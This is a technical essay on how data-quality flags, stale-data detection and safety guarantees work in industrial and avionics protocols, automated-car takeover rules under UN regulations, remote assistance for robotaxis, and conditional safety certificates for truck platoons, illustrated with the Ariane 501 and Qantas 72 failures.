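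The accuracy of an age check depends on the clock that produced the timestamp, so the timestamp includes a quality record. This record gives the clock's accuracy as the number of reliable binary digits in the fraction of a second. Ten digits mean an accuracy of 1/1,024 of a second, or about 1 ms, and seven mean about 8 ms. If a receiver accepts readings up to 20 ms old, a reading that appears to be 15 ms old is acceptable with the ten-digit clock, but with the seven-digit clock it may be about 23 ms old, which is over the limit.

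Receivers can greatly simplify these flags. Siemens' *SIPROTEC 5, High-Voltage Bay Controller, Manual* (2017) describes how one substation device handles GOOSE messages, the fast broadcasts that substation devices use to report changes to each other. If any of the detailed reasons is set, the device treats the value as invalid, even if the sender didn't. The engineer can also set a substitute, which the device passes to its functions when the original value is invalid or doesn't arrive. A receiver can easily detect missing messages, because the sender repeats its GOOSE message even when nothing has changed, and each message includes the longest time the receiver may wait for the next one.

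When a value is unknown, the right substitute depends on how the receiver uses it. A disconnector is a switch that must not interrupt a current, so an interlock allows it to open only when the circuit breaker next to it is open. If the breaker's position is unknown, the safe substitute for the interlock is "closed", which keeps the disconnector where it is. A repair crew's display should show "unknown" instead, because "closed" would be a guess.

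### OPC UA: status codes and two timestamps

OPC UA lets industrial machines from different makers exchange data with each other and with the software that supervises them. A server sends each value to a client with a 32-bit status code. Under the OPC Foundation's *7.38 StatusCode*, the top two bits give the severity as Good, Uncertain or Bad. The client must check the code before using a result, take care with an Uncertain result and never use a Bad one. The fourth two-bit pattern has no meaning yet, and clients should treat it as Bad.

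Another 12 bits encode the reason, from a list that senders may not extend on their own. For example, a value may be Uncertain because it combines several sources and fewer than required are Good, because of a calibration fault, or because a sensor is at the limit of its range.

The code can also indicate that a value's meaning has changed. If an engineer switches a tank's thermometer from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a reading of 140 changes from a warm temperature to one well above the boiling point of water. The sender should set a bit indicating that the receiver must look up the unit again before processing the value. A similar bit indicates a change in the layout of a complex value. The sender sets this layout bit in only one notification for each item the receiver monitors, so a receiver that ignores it will not be warned again.

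OPC UA has no status for stale data. According to the OPC Foundation's *7.3 Data Access status codes*, the receiver is responsible for detecting it from the timestamps. The OPC Foundation's *7.11 DataValue* describes two timestamps. The source timestamp should show when the value or its status last changed. The server timestamp shows when the server last received the value or when the value was last known to be accurate. In the specification's example, a device checks its value every 0.5 seconds and sends an update only when the value changes. If the last change was three minutes ago and the connection is good, the source timestamp is three minutes old, but the server timestamp is never more than half a second old. A receiver that used the source timestamp to check for stale data would discard this value even though it is current.

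The server timestamp is misleading when the connection fails. The server may keep sending the last good value, with the status Uncertain and a code for lost communication, but the timestamp then gives the time of the last connection check. The time when the value was last known to be true is no longer available. If the server checks the connection every second, an hour-old value arrives with a timestamp from the past second. Only the status code shows that something is wrong, so the receiver has to read it together with the timestamp.

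Manually entered values can also mislead a receiver. If an operator disconnects an input and forces a value by hand, the code is a variety of Good, whereas overwriting an operational value produces a variety of Uncertain. A receiver is only required to check the severity, and one that checks nothing else would take the forced value for a measurement.

### DDS: promises about time

The Data Distribution Service (DDS) is a standard for software that passes data between programs in control systems, sensor networks and simulations. A sender publishes values under a topic, such as "boiler pressure", and DDS delivers them to every program that subscribes to that topic. *Data Distribution Service (DDS), v1.4* (2014), from the industry consortium Object Management Group, requires senders and receivers to declare their requirements before any data flows, and DDS monitors whether the senders meet them.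 The standard has no list of codes for doubtful values.

In the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a deadline is the longest permitted gap between updates. If a sender offers an update at least every 20 ms and a receiver requires one at least every 50 ms, DDS connects them. If the sender offers one only every 100 ms, DDS refuses the connection and notifies both sides. After connecting them, DDS notifies both whenever an update is late.

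Liveliness shows whether the sender is still there, and it works as a lease. In the automatic setting, DDS renews the lease as long as the sender's process is running and the link is up. OMG points out that this detects a crashed process but not a fault in the application's logic. A program stuck in an endless loop would still count as alive. Under the manual settings, the application has to renew the lease, either by publishing a value or by an explicit call. The strictest setting requires this for each stream of data, so that one working part of a program can't keep the leases of the others active.

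Lifespan is how long a value may be used. DDS adds it to the source timestamp to get an expiry time, after which it stops delivering the value and deletes it from the receivers' stores. It can't delete copies that an application has already taken into its own memory, so the application has to check their age itself.

DDS can also switch to a backup sender. If several senders publish the same value, each can have a strength, and receivers accept data only from the strongest one that is alive and has met its deadline. Each receiver selects the sender separately and may switch at a different moment, so two controllers can briefly act on different sensors. DDS doesn't notify the senders which of them the receivers are using.

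The deadline, the lease and the lifespan are infinite by default. Until an engineer sets them, DDS never reports an update as late or a sender as dead, and no value expires. DDS also has a latency budget, the longest acceptable delay in delivering a value, but it is only a hint, and DDS doesn't have to report when a delivery exceeds it.

### How the four standards compare

| | Permitted states | Who sets them | What the receiver must do | How the receiver detects old data |
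|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARINC 429 | Normal, no computed data, test, failure | The sending unit | Know the coding for each label and use only normal values as measurements | Time since the last word |
| IEC 61850 | Good, questionable, invalid, plus reasons | The sending device, and operators for blocked or substituted values | Check the validity, then apply its own rule for doubtful values | Old-data mark, timestamp, missing repeats |
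| OPC UA | Good, Uncertain, Bad, plus reasons | The server | Check the severity every time and never use a Bad value | Two timestamps, read together with the status |
| DDS | On time or late, alive or not alive, current or expired | DDS, from limits that both sides declare | Declare its limits and respond to the notices | Deadline and lifespan |

Many installations use several standards at once, and a flag can change when it is translated from one to another. Some industrial devices send a last known value marked Bad. OPC UA doesn't allow a value with a Bad status, so the server has to send the same value as Uncertain. A receiver that may use Uncertain values with care can then act on one that the device had marked Bad. *EN 62361-2:2013* (2013), a European standard, maps the quality codes of IEC 61850, OPC UA and several other systems onto each other and records the detail that each translation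 loses.

Detail also gets lost when a device computes a new value from old ones. Under guidance for IEC 61850, a device doesn't pass on the detailed reasons attached to its inputs. Phasors describe the size and timing of an alternating current, and devices calculate them from a series of samples. A committee asked for an exception for phasors because the receiver needs to know what was wrong with the samples. According to UCAIug's *IEC61850-7-5 #6545*, a working group agreed in October 2023 to soften the wording, so that devices "typically" don't pass the reasons on.

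A flag that shows no problem can mean either that a check found none or that nothing was checked. An OPC UA server that doesn't support status information must report Good. In IEC 61850, a device that can't detect a particular reason for doubt leaves the flag for that reason at its default, "false". Lonkar's rule for missing confidence scores has no counterpart here.

### One reading over 300 milliseconds

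Suppose a boiler normally runs at up to 8.0 bar and must stay below 8.4. The pressure can rise by at most 2 bar per second, so it takes at least 200 ms to get from 8.0 to 8.4. A relief valve takes 50 ms to open, and the controller runs every 10 ms. For the valve to open in time, the controller must stop using a reading of 8.0 bar once it is 200 − 50 − 10 = 140 ms old.

The pressure sensor publishes a reading every 20 ms through DDS, with a deadline of 50 ms, a lifespan of 140 ms and a lease of 300 ms. The controller reads the latest value from the DDS store each cycle and keeps no copy. Just after the sensor publishes a reading, its cable comes loose.

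| Time since the reading | What happens | State of the reading | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The sensor measures 8.0 bar | Good | Nothing yet |
| 2 ms | The reading arrives | Good | Uses it |
| 22 and 42 ms | Two updates fail to arrive | Good | Keeps using it |
| 52 ms | DDS reports a missed deadline | Questionable | Stops increasing the heat |
| 140 ms | The lifespan ends and DDS deletes the reading | Expired | Opens the relief valve by 150 ms |
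| 200 ms | The valve is open at the latest | Expired | Shuts down the burner |
| About 300 ms | The lease lapses | Expired | Reports a dead sensor to maintenance |

Substitution could begin at 52 ms. If a second, lower-priority sensor publishes the same pressure, DDS switches to it when the main sensor misses its deadline, and the controller gets a fresh reading within about 20 ms. Without a second sensor, the controller can hold the last value for a while, but the fallback must begin at 140 ms.

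The controller itself applies the label "questionable", because DDS reports only the missed deadline. With IEC 61850, the receiver would get the old-data mark. An OPC UA server passing the reading to an operator's screen would still send 8.0 bar, but marked as an Uncertain last usable value.

The calculation assumes that the clocks agree. If the sensor's clock is 100 ms fast, the reading expires at 240 ms and the relief valve may not be open until 300 ms, when the pressure could be 8.6 bar. OMG allows DDS to count from the time of arrival instead, but only if it detects that the clocks disagree. If the sensor had jammed at 8.0 bar and kept sending that figure every 20 ms, marked good and with a correct timestamp, no deadline would have passed and the valve would have stayed shut.

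### Ariane 501: error codes used as flight data

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 39 seconds after main engine ignition. *ARIANE 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry's report, traces the loss to the two units that measured the rocket's attitude and movement. The units had identical hardware and software, and one was active while the other stood by as a backup. The main computer was to switch to the backup if it detected that the active unit had failed, provided that the backup was working.

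The fault began in a routine that aligned the unit's sensors before lift-off, on the assumption that the rocket was standing still. The engineers had reused it from Ariane 4, where it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that a countdown could resume quickly after a late hold. On Ariane 5 it also kept running after lift-off, although it no longer served a purpose by then.

The routine calculated a figure related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can be no larger than 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and the figure exceeded that maximum. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They left this one unprotected because they believed it had a large margin of safety.

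The specification required a unit that encountered any such error to report the failure on the data bus, store the details and shut down its processor. The backup did so first, at 36.7 seconds, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later. The main computer could not switch to the backup because it had already shut down during the previous 72 ms data cycle.

By then, the active unit was sending a diagnostic bit pattern that described its own state. The main computer interpreted the pattern as flight data and calculated a large deviation in the rocket's attitude that had not occurred. To correct it, the computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and disintegrated.

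The backup protected the rocket only against random faults, which rarely stop both units on the same flight. But the two units ran the same software on the same trajectory, so an error that stopped one would also stop the other. Lions attributes this to the Ariane programme's habit of designing only for random hardware failures. ESA's *Ariane 501 Presentation of Inquiry Board report* lists a review of how the rocket manages double failures among the agency's corrective measures.

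The rocket would still have been lost if the main computer had rejected the diagnostic pattern. The inquiry board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped, because no other source of attitude data was left. It criticized the decision to shut down the processors, since the failed routine served no purpose during the flight and both units were otherwise healthy. It recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates.

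Sending a best estimate works only if the receiver can tell it from a normal reading. The sender could mark the estimate as Uncertain in OPC UA or as questionable in IEC 61850. ARINC 429 has no code between normal and failure, so the sender would have to mark the estimate as one or the other.

The board also wanted every critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits. The units depended on horizontal velocity building up no faster than on Ariane 4, but nobody had written this into their specification. A statement of this limit would have exposed the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory before launch, whereas a status flag could report the problem only in flight, after the limit had been exceeded.

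### Qantas 72: wrong data marked as valid

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 operating as Qantas flight 72 from Singapore to Perth suddenly pitched nose-down while cruising at 37,000 feet. Less than three minutes later, it pitched down again. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau published its final report in 2011.

The aircraft had three units that supplied air and motion data to the flight control computers. The data included the angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. If this angle gets too high, the wing loses lift, so the computers automatically push the nose down. One unit began to send false values in short spikes, some of which put the angle of attack at about 50 degrees when it was actually about 2. The unit didn't detect the error and marked these values as valid.

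The investigators concluded that the unit had probably attached the label for one quantity to the data for another, sending altitude data labelled as angle of attack. A receiver can identify the number in an ARINC 429 word only by its label. The investigators never established what triggered the fault.

Besides checking the flag, the flight control computers compared the three angle-of-attack values. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they stopped using its source. For the flight controls, they normally averaged two of the values. If either deviated, they held the last good average for 1.2 seconds and then returned to the current values.

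The spikes were too short for the one-second test to catch. A single spike did no harm, because the computers held the old average while it passed. But if another spike was present 1.2 seconds after the first, the computers included it in the new average. With one value at 50 degrees and the other at 2, the average is 26, far above the angle at which the computers push the nose down.

The second and third sensors were available and correct, so the computers had the evidence to reject the spike. The procedure didn't use that evidence when it was needed, and Airbus later changed it.

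On Ariane 501, the sender detected and reported its fault, but the receiver used its output anyway. On Qantas 72, the sender didn't detect its fault, so the receiver got no warning. A flag helps only if the sender can detect its own fault and the receiver acts on the flag. Comparing sources can reveal a fault that the sender can't detect, but not if the sources share the fault, as the two identical units on Ariane 501 did.

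### Flags and probabilities

None of the four standards has a status field for a probability. The strength of a DDS sender is a number, but it only ranks the sender against others. The clock accuracy in IEC 61850 is also graded, but it describes the timestamp, not whether the value is correct. All four standards can carry a probability as ordinary data, just as a GPS receiver can report its protection level as a distance. DDS makes this easiest because the application defines its own data format. However, the standards don't require receivers to act on the probability. An OPC UA receiver must reject a value marked Bad, but it doesn't have to reject one marked Good that comes with a stated probability of 0.3.

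A receiver can estimate a probability from past flags if it later learns which readings were right. Suppose that acting on a wrong reading costs a plant 50,000 and a precautionary shutdown costs 2,000. By the rule for acting alone, the plant should keep running only if the probability that the reading is right exceeds 1 − 2,000/50,000 = 0.96. If 90% of one sensor's questionable readings have turned out to be right, continuing costs 5,000 on average, so the plant should shut down. Another maker's sensor may flag any reading slightly out of range as questionable, and 99% of those readings may be right. Continuing then costs 500 on average, so the plant should keep running. The receiver needs a separate record for each sender because the right response to the same flag depends on who sent it.

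## How an automated car asks its driver to take over

A car that drives itself on some roads has to return control to the driver when it can't continue, and the driver may be reading email with both hands off the wheel. An industrial controller checks a status flag within milliseconds, but a driver has to notice the signal, look up, understand the traffic and take hold of the wheel. That takes seconds, and a car at 130 km/h travels 36 metres every second.

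### Operating conditions and SAE levels

The operational design domain is the set of conditions a driving system is built for, such as road types, speeds, weather and time of day. A system built for motorways in clear weather is outside its domain on a city street or in thick fog. An automated car's manufacturer has to write these limits down, and the car has to check them as it drives. Nobody wrote down the equivalent limits for the measuring units on Ariane 501.

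SAE International, an engineering association, grades driving automation from level 0 to level 5. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in whether the driver or the car monitors the road, and in which of them must respond when the automation fails or reaches its limits.

| SAE level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system can't continue |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver | The driver, at any moment and perhaps without warning |
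| 3 | The system | The driver, after a request |
| 4 | The system | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop |

The takeover request matters most at level 3. At level 2, which *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) covers in its rules on driver assistance, the driver should already be watching the road. At level 4, the car must be able to manage even if nobody responds to the request, so the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles leave out monitoring whether a driver is available.

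### What triggers a request

*UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping, a level 3 function that steers, accelerates and brakes for long periods without driver input. It also requires the car to stop by itself if the driver doesn't respond, which level 3 does not. The driver may use the function only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic.

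The original version had a speed limit of 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raise it to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself to reach a safer stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an online record of later changes, lists four supplements up to June 2025. Their summaries include no change to the speed limit or the timing of takeover requests.

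The regulation calls the request a transition demand. Several things can trigger it, and the permitted delay depends on the trigger.

| Trigger | Example | When the car must issue the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Planned event | The exit where the route leaves the motorway | Early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds |
| Unplanned event | Roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings | On detecting it |
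| Failure | A lost sensor | Immediately on detecting it |
| Driver unavailable | The driver's eyes stay closed | After at most 15 seconds of warning |
| Driver absent | The seat is empty for more than a second, or the belt is open | On detecting it |
| Driver input | The driver presses a pedal or sets the indicator | Once the input is strong enough to look intentional |

The regulation defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen at some point. The manufacturer must declare which types of situation lead to a demand. As with the fault model of a GPS receiver, the guarantee covers only the problems that somebody has listed and the equipment can detect. A car that mistakes a faded line for a lane marking will issue no demand, just as the faulty unit on Qantas 72 gave no warning.

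The driver also signals availability to the car, and that signal expires unless it is renewed. The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking, a head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. When the signal expires, the car warns the driver for up to 15 seconds before demanding that they take over, then waits at least another 10 seconds before it begins to stop. If a driver falls asleep just after the last sign and each step takes the time stated, the car begins to stop 55 seconds later. At 130 km/h, it covers about two kilometres in that time, and it has to drive them safely without anyone ready to help.

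### How the demand escalates

| Time since the demand began | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Show a visual signal with a sound or vibration, display a picture of hands on a steering wheel, and suspend films, email and the like on its own screens |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Intensify the demand, add vibration or another warning the driver can feel, and keep this up until the demand ends |
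| 10 seconds at the earliest | Begin the minimum risk manoeuvre, switch on the hazard lights and make the signal more urgent, for example by flashing red |
| At a standstill | Switch the function off and stay put until the driver moves the car |

The fallback is a minimum risk manoeuvre, in which the car slows down and stops in the safest place it can reach. This may be the hard shoulder or, if the car can't change lanes, its own lane. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s², although a brief jolt is allowed as a warning. The driver can end the manoeuvre by taking over. After a complete stop, the function stays unavailable until the driver restarts the engine.

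In ordinary cases, the car must wait at least ten seconds before beginning the manoeuvre, and the regulation sets no general deadline for starting it. In a severe failure, such as a loss of power or sudden drop in tyre pressure, the car may begin at once. The driver could then have no time to respond before the car starts slowing down.

The car also needs evidence that the driver has accepted control before it hands over. When the car demands a takeover, the driver can take control by overriding the steering, or by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel. Taking hold of the wheel is enough only if the car confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking the driver's gaze. Once the automated driving function is off, the car must not switch automatically to a simpler function that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because the driver might not know which part of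 the driving the car was still doing.

The driver gets less information than the car records. The display must tell the driver to take over, but apart from a failure warning, it doesn't have to give a reason. The car's data recorder must store which of eight causes triggered the takeover demand. It must also store the time to within a second, so an investigator's estimate of the interval between two entries may be off by up to two seconds.

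### What ten seconds means on the road

The distance in metres covered before the manoeuvre starts is ten times the speed in metres per second. 60 km/h is 16.7 m/s and 130 km/h is 36.1 m/s. Braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a further v²/(2a) metres.

| | 60 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the demand must intensify (4 s) | 67 m | 144 m |
| Distance before the manoeuvre may begin (10 s) | 167 m | 361 m |
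| Stopping distance at 4 m/s² | 35 m | 163 m |
| Total from the demand to a standstill | 201 m | 524 m |
| Minimum forward range of the sensors | 46 m | 150 m |

For a planned event, the car can use the total directly. If it approaches its exit at 130 km/h and doesn't slow down while it waits, it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before the exit. If the driver did nothing, the car would come to rest about 19 seconds after the demand. With gentler braking, at 2 m/s², the total rises to about 687 metres. The car may also slow down during the ten seconds, which shortens the distance.

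The same calculation fails for an unplanned event. If a car doing 130 km/h first detects a blocked lane at 150 metres, it will reach the obstacle in 4.2 seconds. At 60 km/h, with a detection range of 46 metres, it will reach the obstacle in 2.8 seconds. The car cannot give the driver ten seconds in either case unless it slows down.

The United Nations regulation requires the car to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over, and to be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help. Braking at 5 m/s² from 130 km/h takes about 130 metres. That leaves 20 metres of the sensors' range, or about half a second, for the car to react. The driver can't do much in that time, so the car has to brake by itself.

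The car must also slow down when its sensors can't detect far enough ahead. The regulation allows a maximum of 100 km/h for a detection range of 90 metres. In light fog, the driver's first sign of trouble may therefore be the car slowing down, well before any demand to take over.

### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to respond when automation hands back control. The average was about 2.7 seconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels nearly 100 metres. Drivers were faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over earlier in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. Age had no consistent effect.

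The average of 2.7 seconds is well within the ten-second limit, but drivers in experiments expect something to happen. In normal use, a driver may go weeks without an unexpected request to take over, and so lack the recent practice that shortened response times in the studies. Drivers also respond faster when a request is urgent, so their quick responses in emergencies don't show how fast they would respond to a routine request that gives them ten seconds.

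Average takeover times can also hide the slowest drivers, who matter most. If nine drivers take over in 2 seconds and one needs 12, the average is 3 seconds, but the car has already begun to stop by the time the tenth driver responds. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, caution that collisions come from such outliers. Takeover times also vary more when their average is higher, so a distraction that slows drivers on average is likely to slow some of them much more.

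Martens and Zhang add that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver can take the wheel in two seconds without knowing whether there is a lorry in the next lane.

In a newer analysis of 51 studies, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, take-over times were 64.7% shorter with take-over alerts and 14.8% shorter with head-up displays, which project information onto the windscreen. At those rates, a driver who would otherwise need 6 seconds would need about 2.1 seconds with an alert or 5.1 seconds with a head-up display. Getting the driver's attention appears to matter much more than where the information is shown.

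### Continuous display or a single demand

A transition demand is a status flag that is either on or off. The car could also show its confidence continuously, so that the driver can see it falling before the demand arrives.

In *Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (2013), Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator where snow reduced the car's ability to drive itself. One group saw a continuous display of that ability and the other did not. On average, drivers with the display took control faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the automation less.

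In *Automation Transparency* (2019), Kunze and colleagues showed simulator drivers a stylised heartbeat and a number that changed with the system's uncertainty while the drivers did a visual search task. With the display, drivers adjusted how much they watched the road according to the level of uncertainty and took over more safely in critical situations. But the display also increased their workload and interfered with the search task.

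A simpler signal can also help. Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, showed one group of simulator drivers a symbol when the automation was uncertain. When the automation failed, these drivers had more time left before a collision than the group without the symbol. They also reported more trust in the system, the opposite of the result in the snow experiment. The right amount of trust depends on how reliable the system is, so a change in trust is hard to judge by itself.

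A continuous display of the car's confidence should help most when conditions worsen gradually. If snow covers the lane markings over several minutes, a driver who sees the confidence falling can put the phone away and look at the traffic before the car asks for help. If a load fell off a truck, the display would show high confidence until that moment and give the driver no early warning.

The argument for a single demand is that level 3 lets the driver stop watching the road. A driver who has to keep checking a confidence figure is doing part of the monitoring again, as at level 2, and this added to drivers' workload in the heartbeat experiment. A driver looking at a phone may miss the figure altogether. The larger analysis supports this, since drivers responded faster to requests with a sound or vibration than to purely visual ones. The driver also has to decide how low the figure must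 fall before taking over. A driver with four seconds doesn't have time to think about a displayed confidence, whereas people in studies of office tasks and chatbots often do.

All three experiments compared drivers with and without the extra information, so they don't show that it could replace the demand. The evidence better fits using both, with a quiet display for gradual changes and a loud demand at the limit. Regulation No. 157 requires the light that shows the function is active to stay constant in normal operation and change when a demand begins. That light can't also show confidence, so the manufacturer would need a separate display.

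### The new UN rules

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls them the first global regulations of their kind. The rules are Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185, each under a different treaty.

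Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the 1958 treaty six months to object. The regulation will take effect around 30 January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do so.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests than the older ones. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), they put more weight on the manufacturer's safety management, on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. An inspector can check with a stopwatch that a car waits ten seconds, but has to judge whether the evidence about drivers in a safety case is convincing. The new approach suits systems that work in very different conditions, but it makes two manufacturers' claims harder to compare.

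The older regulation may also come to cover fewer systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) records a proposal to exempt lane-keeping functions already approved under the new rules. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the new rules as the start of an evolving framework rather than the definitive validation of the technology.

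### Handing difficult situations to remote staff

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to take over, so operators employ remote staff. In remote assistance, which is a form of deferral, the car sends staff a question, such as whether a lane is closed, and keeps driving itself once it has the answer. Remote driving is a handover, because a distant person steers and brakes over a network. If the video and the commands together take 0.2 seconds to arrive, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres during that delay, plus the distance it covers while the person reacts to a new obstacle.

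Waymo operates driverless taxis in several American cities and has remote staff who assist them. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that these staff give guidance and do not drive the cars. The car can use their answer along with data from its own sensors.

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how this arrangement can fail. It knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited for answers and added to the congestion. Waymo then updated its software to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

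Such a backlog can build up quickly. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask two questions per hour of driving, and each answer takes a staff member 30 seconds. That is about 17 hours of work every hour, which 25 people can handle. If a power cut makes each car ask a question after every 3 minutes of driving, the 25 people can still answer only 3,000 questions an hour, or 3 per car. Each car then gets an answer every 20 minutes on average and spends more than 16 of those minutes waiting.

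Cars wait longer for help when many others are asking. As with the robot that could ask a person, a car needs less confidence to act alone when help is harder to get. A car that receives the current waiting time could ask only about the most doubtful junctions. But just lowering its confidence threshold would be risky if the power cut also made its own judgements less reliable.

Stopping can also be unsafe. One car waiting at the kerb does little harm, but dozens stopped at junctions can block buses and fire engines. The operator has to plan for many cars needing help at once, because a power cut or network failure affects them all together, just as the same software error shut down both inertial reference systems on Ariane 501.

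The new UN rules leave many terms for remote support of automated cars undefined. According to a proposal for their next version, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the text of Regulation No. 185 refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination. The proposal is to define remote monitoring, assistance and intervention separately. If one term covered all three, a regulator couldn't tell whether an operator's staff only watch the cars, answer queries from them or take control of them.

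## Vehicles that exchange conditional safety guarantees

A carmaker can plan and test how a car signals its driver for help, but two trucks from different makers may meet on the motorway without anyone having tested them together. If they form a platoon, the second truck follows the first closely to save fuel and brakes automatically using data the first sends by radio.

Suppose the leader reports a speed of 80 km/h with a confidence of 0.99. The follower can't tell from this how far off the speed must be to count as wrong, or whether the 0.99 still applies after a wheel sensor has failed. The leader's manufacturer may have measured the 0.99 only on dry roads. To choose a safe gap, the follower needs a limit on the error and the conditions under which that limit holds.

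Farm machinery has the same problem. With tractor implement management, a baler towed behind a tractor can control the tractor's speed and steering. *WAP* (Schneider, Trapp and colleagues, 2021; first published in 2015) reports that the products then on the market worked only for fixed pairs of machines that the manufacturers had analysed together. With 20 tractors, 50 implements and 10 add-on sensors, there would be 10,000 combinations to analyse. Testing each machine separately is not enough, because a fault that is harmless in the baler alone could start the tractor while someone is standing next to it.

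### How a conditional safety certificate works

Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, are machine-readable certificates that list what a system guarantees and under which conditions. They come from Fraunhofer IESE, a German software engineering institute, where Schneider and Trapp described the method in detail in a 2013 journal article. A ConSert has four parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example from a platoon |
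|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | A safety property that the system assures | The leader's reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high |
| Demand | A guarantee that the system needs from another system | The follower needs that limit on the leader's speed error |
| Run-time evidence | A yes/no check during operation | The radio delay is below 300 ms |
| Boolean condition | The combination of demands and evidence that a guarantee requires | Demand met AND delay below 300 ms |

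A system usually has several guarantees, ranked from best to worst, and uses the best one whose condition is true. The baler in Schneider and colleagues' example has three. The best allows full automation anywhere, and the next allows it only in certain areas. The last is always available but rules out automatic steering and starting from a standstill.

Protection against an unintended start has to meet a stricter standard near houses, because Schneider and colleagues assume that bystanders there are at risk during 1% to 10% of operating time, compared with 0.1% to 1% elsewhere. The baler could use its GPS position and a map to determine which standard applies. They point out that this check must itself be safe, since a spoofed position could otherwise allow full automation next to a playground.

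The makers do most of the work before the machines ever meet:

| In advance | In the field |
|---|---|
| The makers analyse the hazards and decide which guarantees to offer | Each system runs its yes/no checks |
| They work out which demands and evidence each guarantee needs | The systems compare their guarantees with each other's demands |
| Safety experts or an authorised body check the argument for every variant | The system in charge selects the best guarantee whose condition is true |

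The evaluation starts with the systems that depend on no others and works up to the one responsible for the whole operation, here the baler. The computers only evaluate formulas that experts have already checked, so they never have to construct a safety argument themselves. The makers must agree on a common vocabulary, because a guarantee about "unintended acceleration" is useless to a receiver that defines the term differently.

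### A two-truck platoon

Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, applied ConSerts to a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leader, and a computer controls the follower's speed. The follower is responsible for the platoon's safety because only it can open the gap if the radio link fails. It has three guarantees:

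- **Short gap:** the link delay is below 300 ms AND the follower's own speed measurement works AND the leader's reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high.
- **Medium gap:** the same, but the leader's reported speed may be up to 4 km/h too high.
- **No platooning:** always available.

The leader can determine its speed from its wheel sensors or from its engine speed. It guarantees the 2 km/h limit if both methods work and the 4 km/h limit if only the engine-speed calculation works.

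To calculate the gap, Reich and colleagues use a formula that Intel and Mobileye published in 2017:

gap = v_F ρ + ½aρ² + (v_F + aρ)² / (2b_F) − v_L² / (2b_L)

The first three terms give the stopping distance of the follower, which drives at speed v_F, may accelerate at a rate of up to a during its reaction time ρ, and then brakes at b_F or harder. The last term is the stopping distance of the leader, which drives at v_L and brakes at b_L at most. The follower must therefore stay further back if the leader can brake very hard.

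Suppose both trucks report 80 km/h. The follower's reaction time is 0.5 seconds, which includes 0.3 seconds for the permitted link delay and 0.2 seconds for its computer and brakes. It may accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and can brake at 5 m/s², the limits for heavy trucks in *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons* (2025). Because the leader's reported speed may be 2 km/h too high, the follower uses 78 km/h for v_L.

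In Reich and colleagues' design, the leader does not report how hard it can brake, so the follower must assume the hardest braking possible. At their example value of 9.81 m/s², the gap is 40 metres. *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (2024) describes a leader that reports its braking capability. If the leader guarantees that it can't brake harder than 6 m/s², the gap shrinks to 25 metres.

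| Situation | v_L | b_L | Reaction time | Safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions hold | 78 km/h | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 25 m |
| The leader's wheel-speed measurement fails | 76 km/h | 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 27 m |
| The leader can't guarantee its braking limit | 78 km/h | 9.81 m/s² | 0.5 s | 40 m |
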